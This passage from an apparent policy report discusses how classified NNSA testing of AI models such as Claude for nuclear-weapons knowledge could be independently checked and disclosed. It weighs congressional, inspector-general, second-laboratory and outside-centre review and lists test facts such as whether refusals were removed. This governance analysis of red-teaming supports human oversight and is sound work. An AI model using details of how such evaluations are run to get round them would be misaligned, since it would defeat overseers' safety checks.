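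The concern about political direction also applies to some extent. NNSA paused work involving Anthropic's models, which shows that the White House can interrupt the agency's work, but not that it has changed a result. The complaint about unpublished rules applies too, because NNSA has not released its agreement with Anthropic or its standard for a dangerous answer.

### Who could check the results?

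People with access to the secret record could check some of what the public cannot. The delays in the table are estimates.

| Who checks | What they could catch | What they would probably miss | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congressional committee | Tests that never took place; public claims that contradict the secret report | Mistakes in weapons physics | None if it reads the report after the model's release |
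| DOE's inspector general | Officials who changed a finding or ignored their own procedures | Mistakes in weapons physics | None before release, but findings could take many months |
| Second weapons laboratory | Wrong marks, missed lines of questioning | Pressure from NNSA, which oversees both laboratories | A few days to mark a sample; about 30 days to repeat the whole test |
| Outside research centre | Weak test design, poor use of the model, statistical errors | Mistakes that only a weapons designer would notice | Weeks or months to arrange clearances at first, then days or weeks for each test |

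A committee's main advantage is that it can act on what it finds, for example by refusing funding or requiring a report by law. But it depends on NNSA to tell it which tests exist, and a member who learns that a company's public statement is misleading may not be free to explain why.

An inspector general's investigation would be the best way to look into suspected interference, because the office can interview staff and compare drafts of a report. But the president can dismiss inspectors general, and in January 2025 President Trump dismissed DOE's along with more than a dozen others.

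Only another weapons laboratory could properly check the hardest answers. Los Alamos could re-mark a sample of Livermore's results, or the reverse, without knowing the original marks. If the first laboratory marked 300 answers, one expert could re-mark a random sample of 60 in about 15 hours, at 15 minutes each. If 15 of the 300 original marks were wrong, the sample would have about a 97 per cent chance of including at least one of them. If only three were wrong, the chance would be about 49 per cent.

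Checking the marks would not reveal questions the first team forgot to ask. To find those, the second laboratory would have to question the model itself, and a full repeat would cost about $960,000 at the earlier midpoint estimate. Two 30-day tests in a row would take 60 days, while a developer releasing eight models a year averages one about every 46 days. Testing at the same time would avoid the delay but take twice as many weapons experts away from other work. A full repeat would make most sense for a model that seemed much more capable than its predecessors.

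The Federation of American Scientists proposes that the Pentagon appoint outside assessors for the NSA's hacking tests. They would come from federally funded research and development centres, which do long-term work for a government sponsor. The Federation suggests several centres with experience in AI and cybersecurity, including MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. The centres' agreements restrict outside work, so they do not depend on money from the developers they would assess. Government officials would still make the final decision, as they do when outside assessors examine cloud services for federal use.

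The Federation accepts that this would take more time and money but considers both manageable, since the centres already have government contracts, technical staff and secure facilities. It also wants NIST to publish criteria for choosing trusted partners, which would address part of the complaint behind the lawsuit.

NNSA already has something like the first half of this proposal, because Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia are federally funded research and development centres. They are less separate from the AI industry than the Federation assumes in its model, since they can sign research agreements with developers and do paid work for companies. They also answer to NNSA, so an assessor with a different sponsor would add some independence. That assessor would need Q clearances and a system approved for Restricted Data, and would still rely on the weapons laboratories to judge the physics.

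The most useful combination would be for a second laboratory to mark a sample of every test and for an outside centre to review the method from time to time. Neither check would need to delay most releases.

### What NNSA could publish

Much of what an outsider needs to know is how the test was carried out, which NNSA could describe without discussing weapons. The table lists such facts for NNSA's testing of Claude, the best-documented case, and shows what Anthropic and NNSA had made public about each by August 2025.

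| Fact | Public information about Claude |
|---|---|
| Model and version | Claude 3 Sonnet, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet planned next; no later versions named |
| Dates | Began in April 2024 and was continuing in August 2025; no dates for each model |
| Hours of testing | Not disclosed |
| Type of access | A secure environment; not disclosed whether testers could fine-tune the model |
| Whether refusals were removed | Not disclosed |
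| Whether testers requested fixes | Not disclosed; the joint classifier does not show that they found a fault |
| Whether they retested the fixes | NNSA checked the classifier's labels; no retest of Claude disclosed |

For other kinds of testing, developers already publish some of these facts. In the Mythos 5.1 card, Anthropic identifies whether each evaluation used the version with or without safeguards, and says that outside evaluators test versions with and without harmlessness training. Publishing the same information about NNSA's tests would tell readers whether a result described the model's knowledge or its willingness to refuse. OpenAI's statement about o1 suggests another useful fact, whether the test used Restricted Data.

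Some of the listed facts could still cause harm if NNSA published them too early. Reporting that it had requested a fix would reveal that the model had a weakness, so NNSA should wait until the developer has made the change and the laboratory has retested the model. If no fix is possible, as with an open-weight model, officials might have to withhold that item. A sudden increase in testing hours could also hint at a worrying result, but NNSA could round the figures and publish them several months later.

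NNSA should publish the facts about the test itself, after the usual classification review, so that readers need not rely on the company's account. For an imaginary Model A, it could write: "We tested version 2 from 4 January to 2 February 2027, using about 1,200 hours of expert time. We tested it with and without refusals, on a system approved for Secret Restricted Data. We requested changes and retested them in March." This would not reveal what weapons knowledge Model A had. But if the company later advertised version 3 as having passed the test, a customer or rival could see that NNSA had tested version 2.
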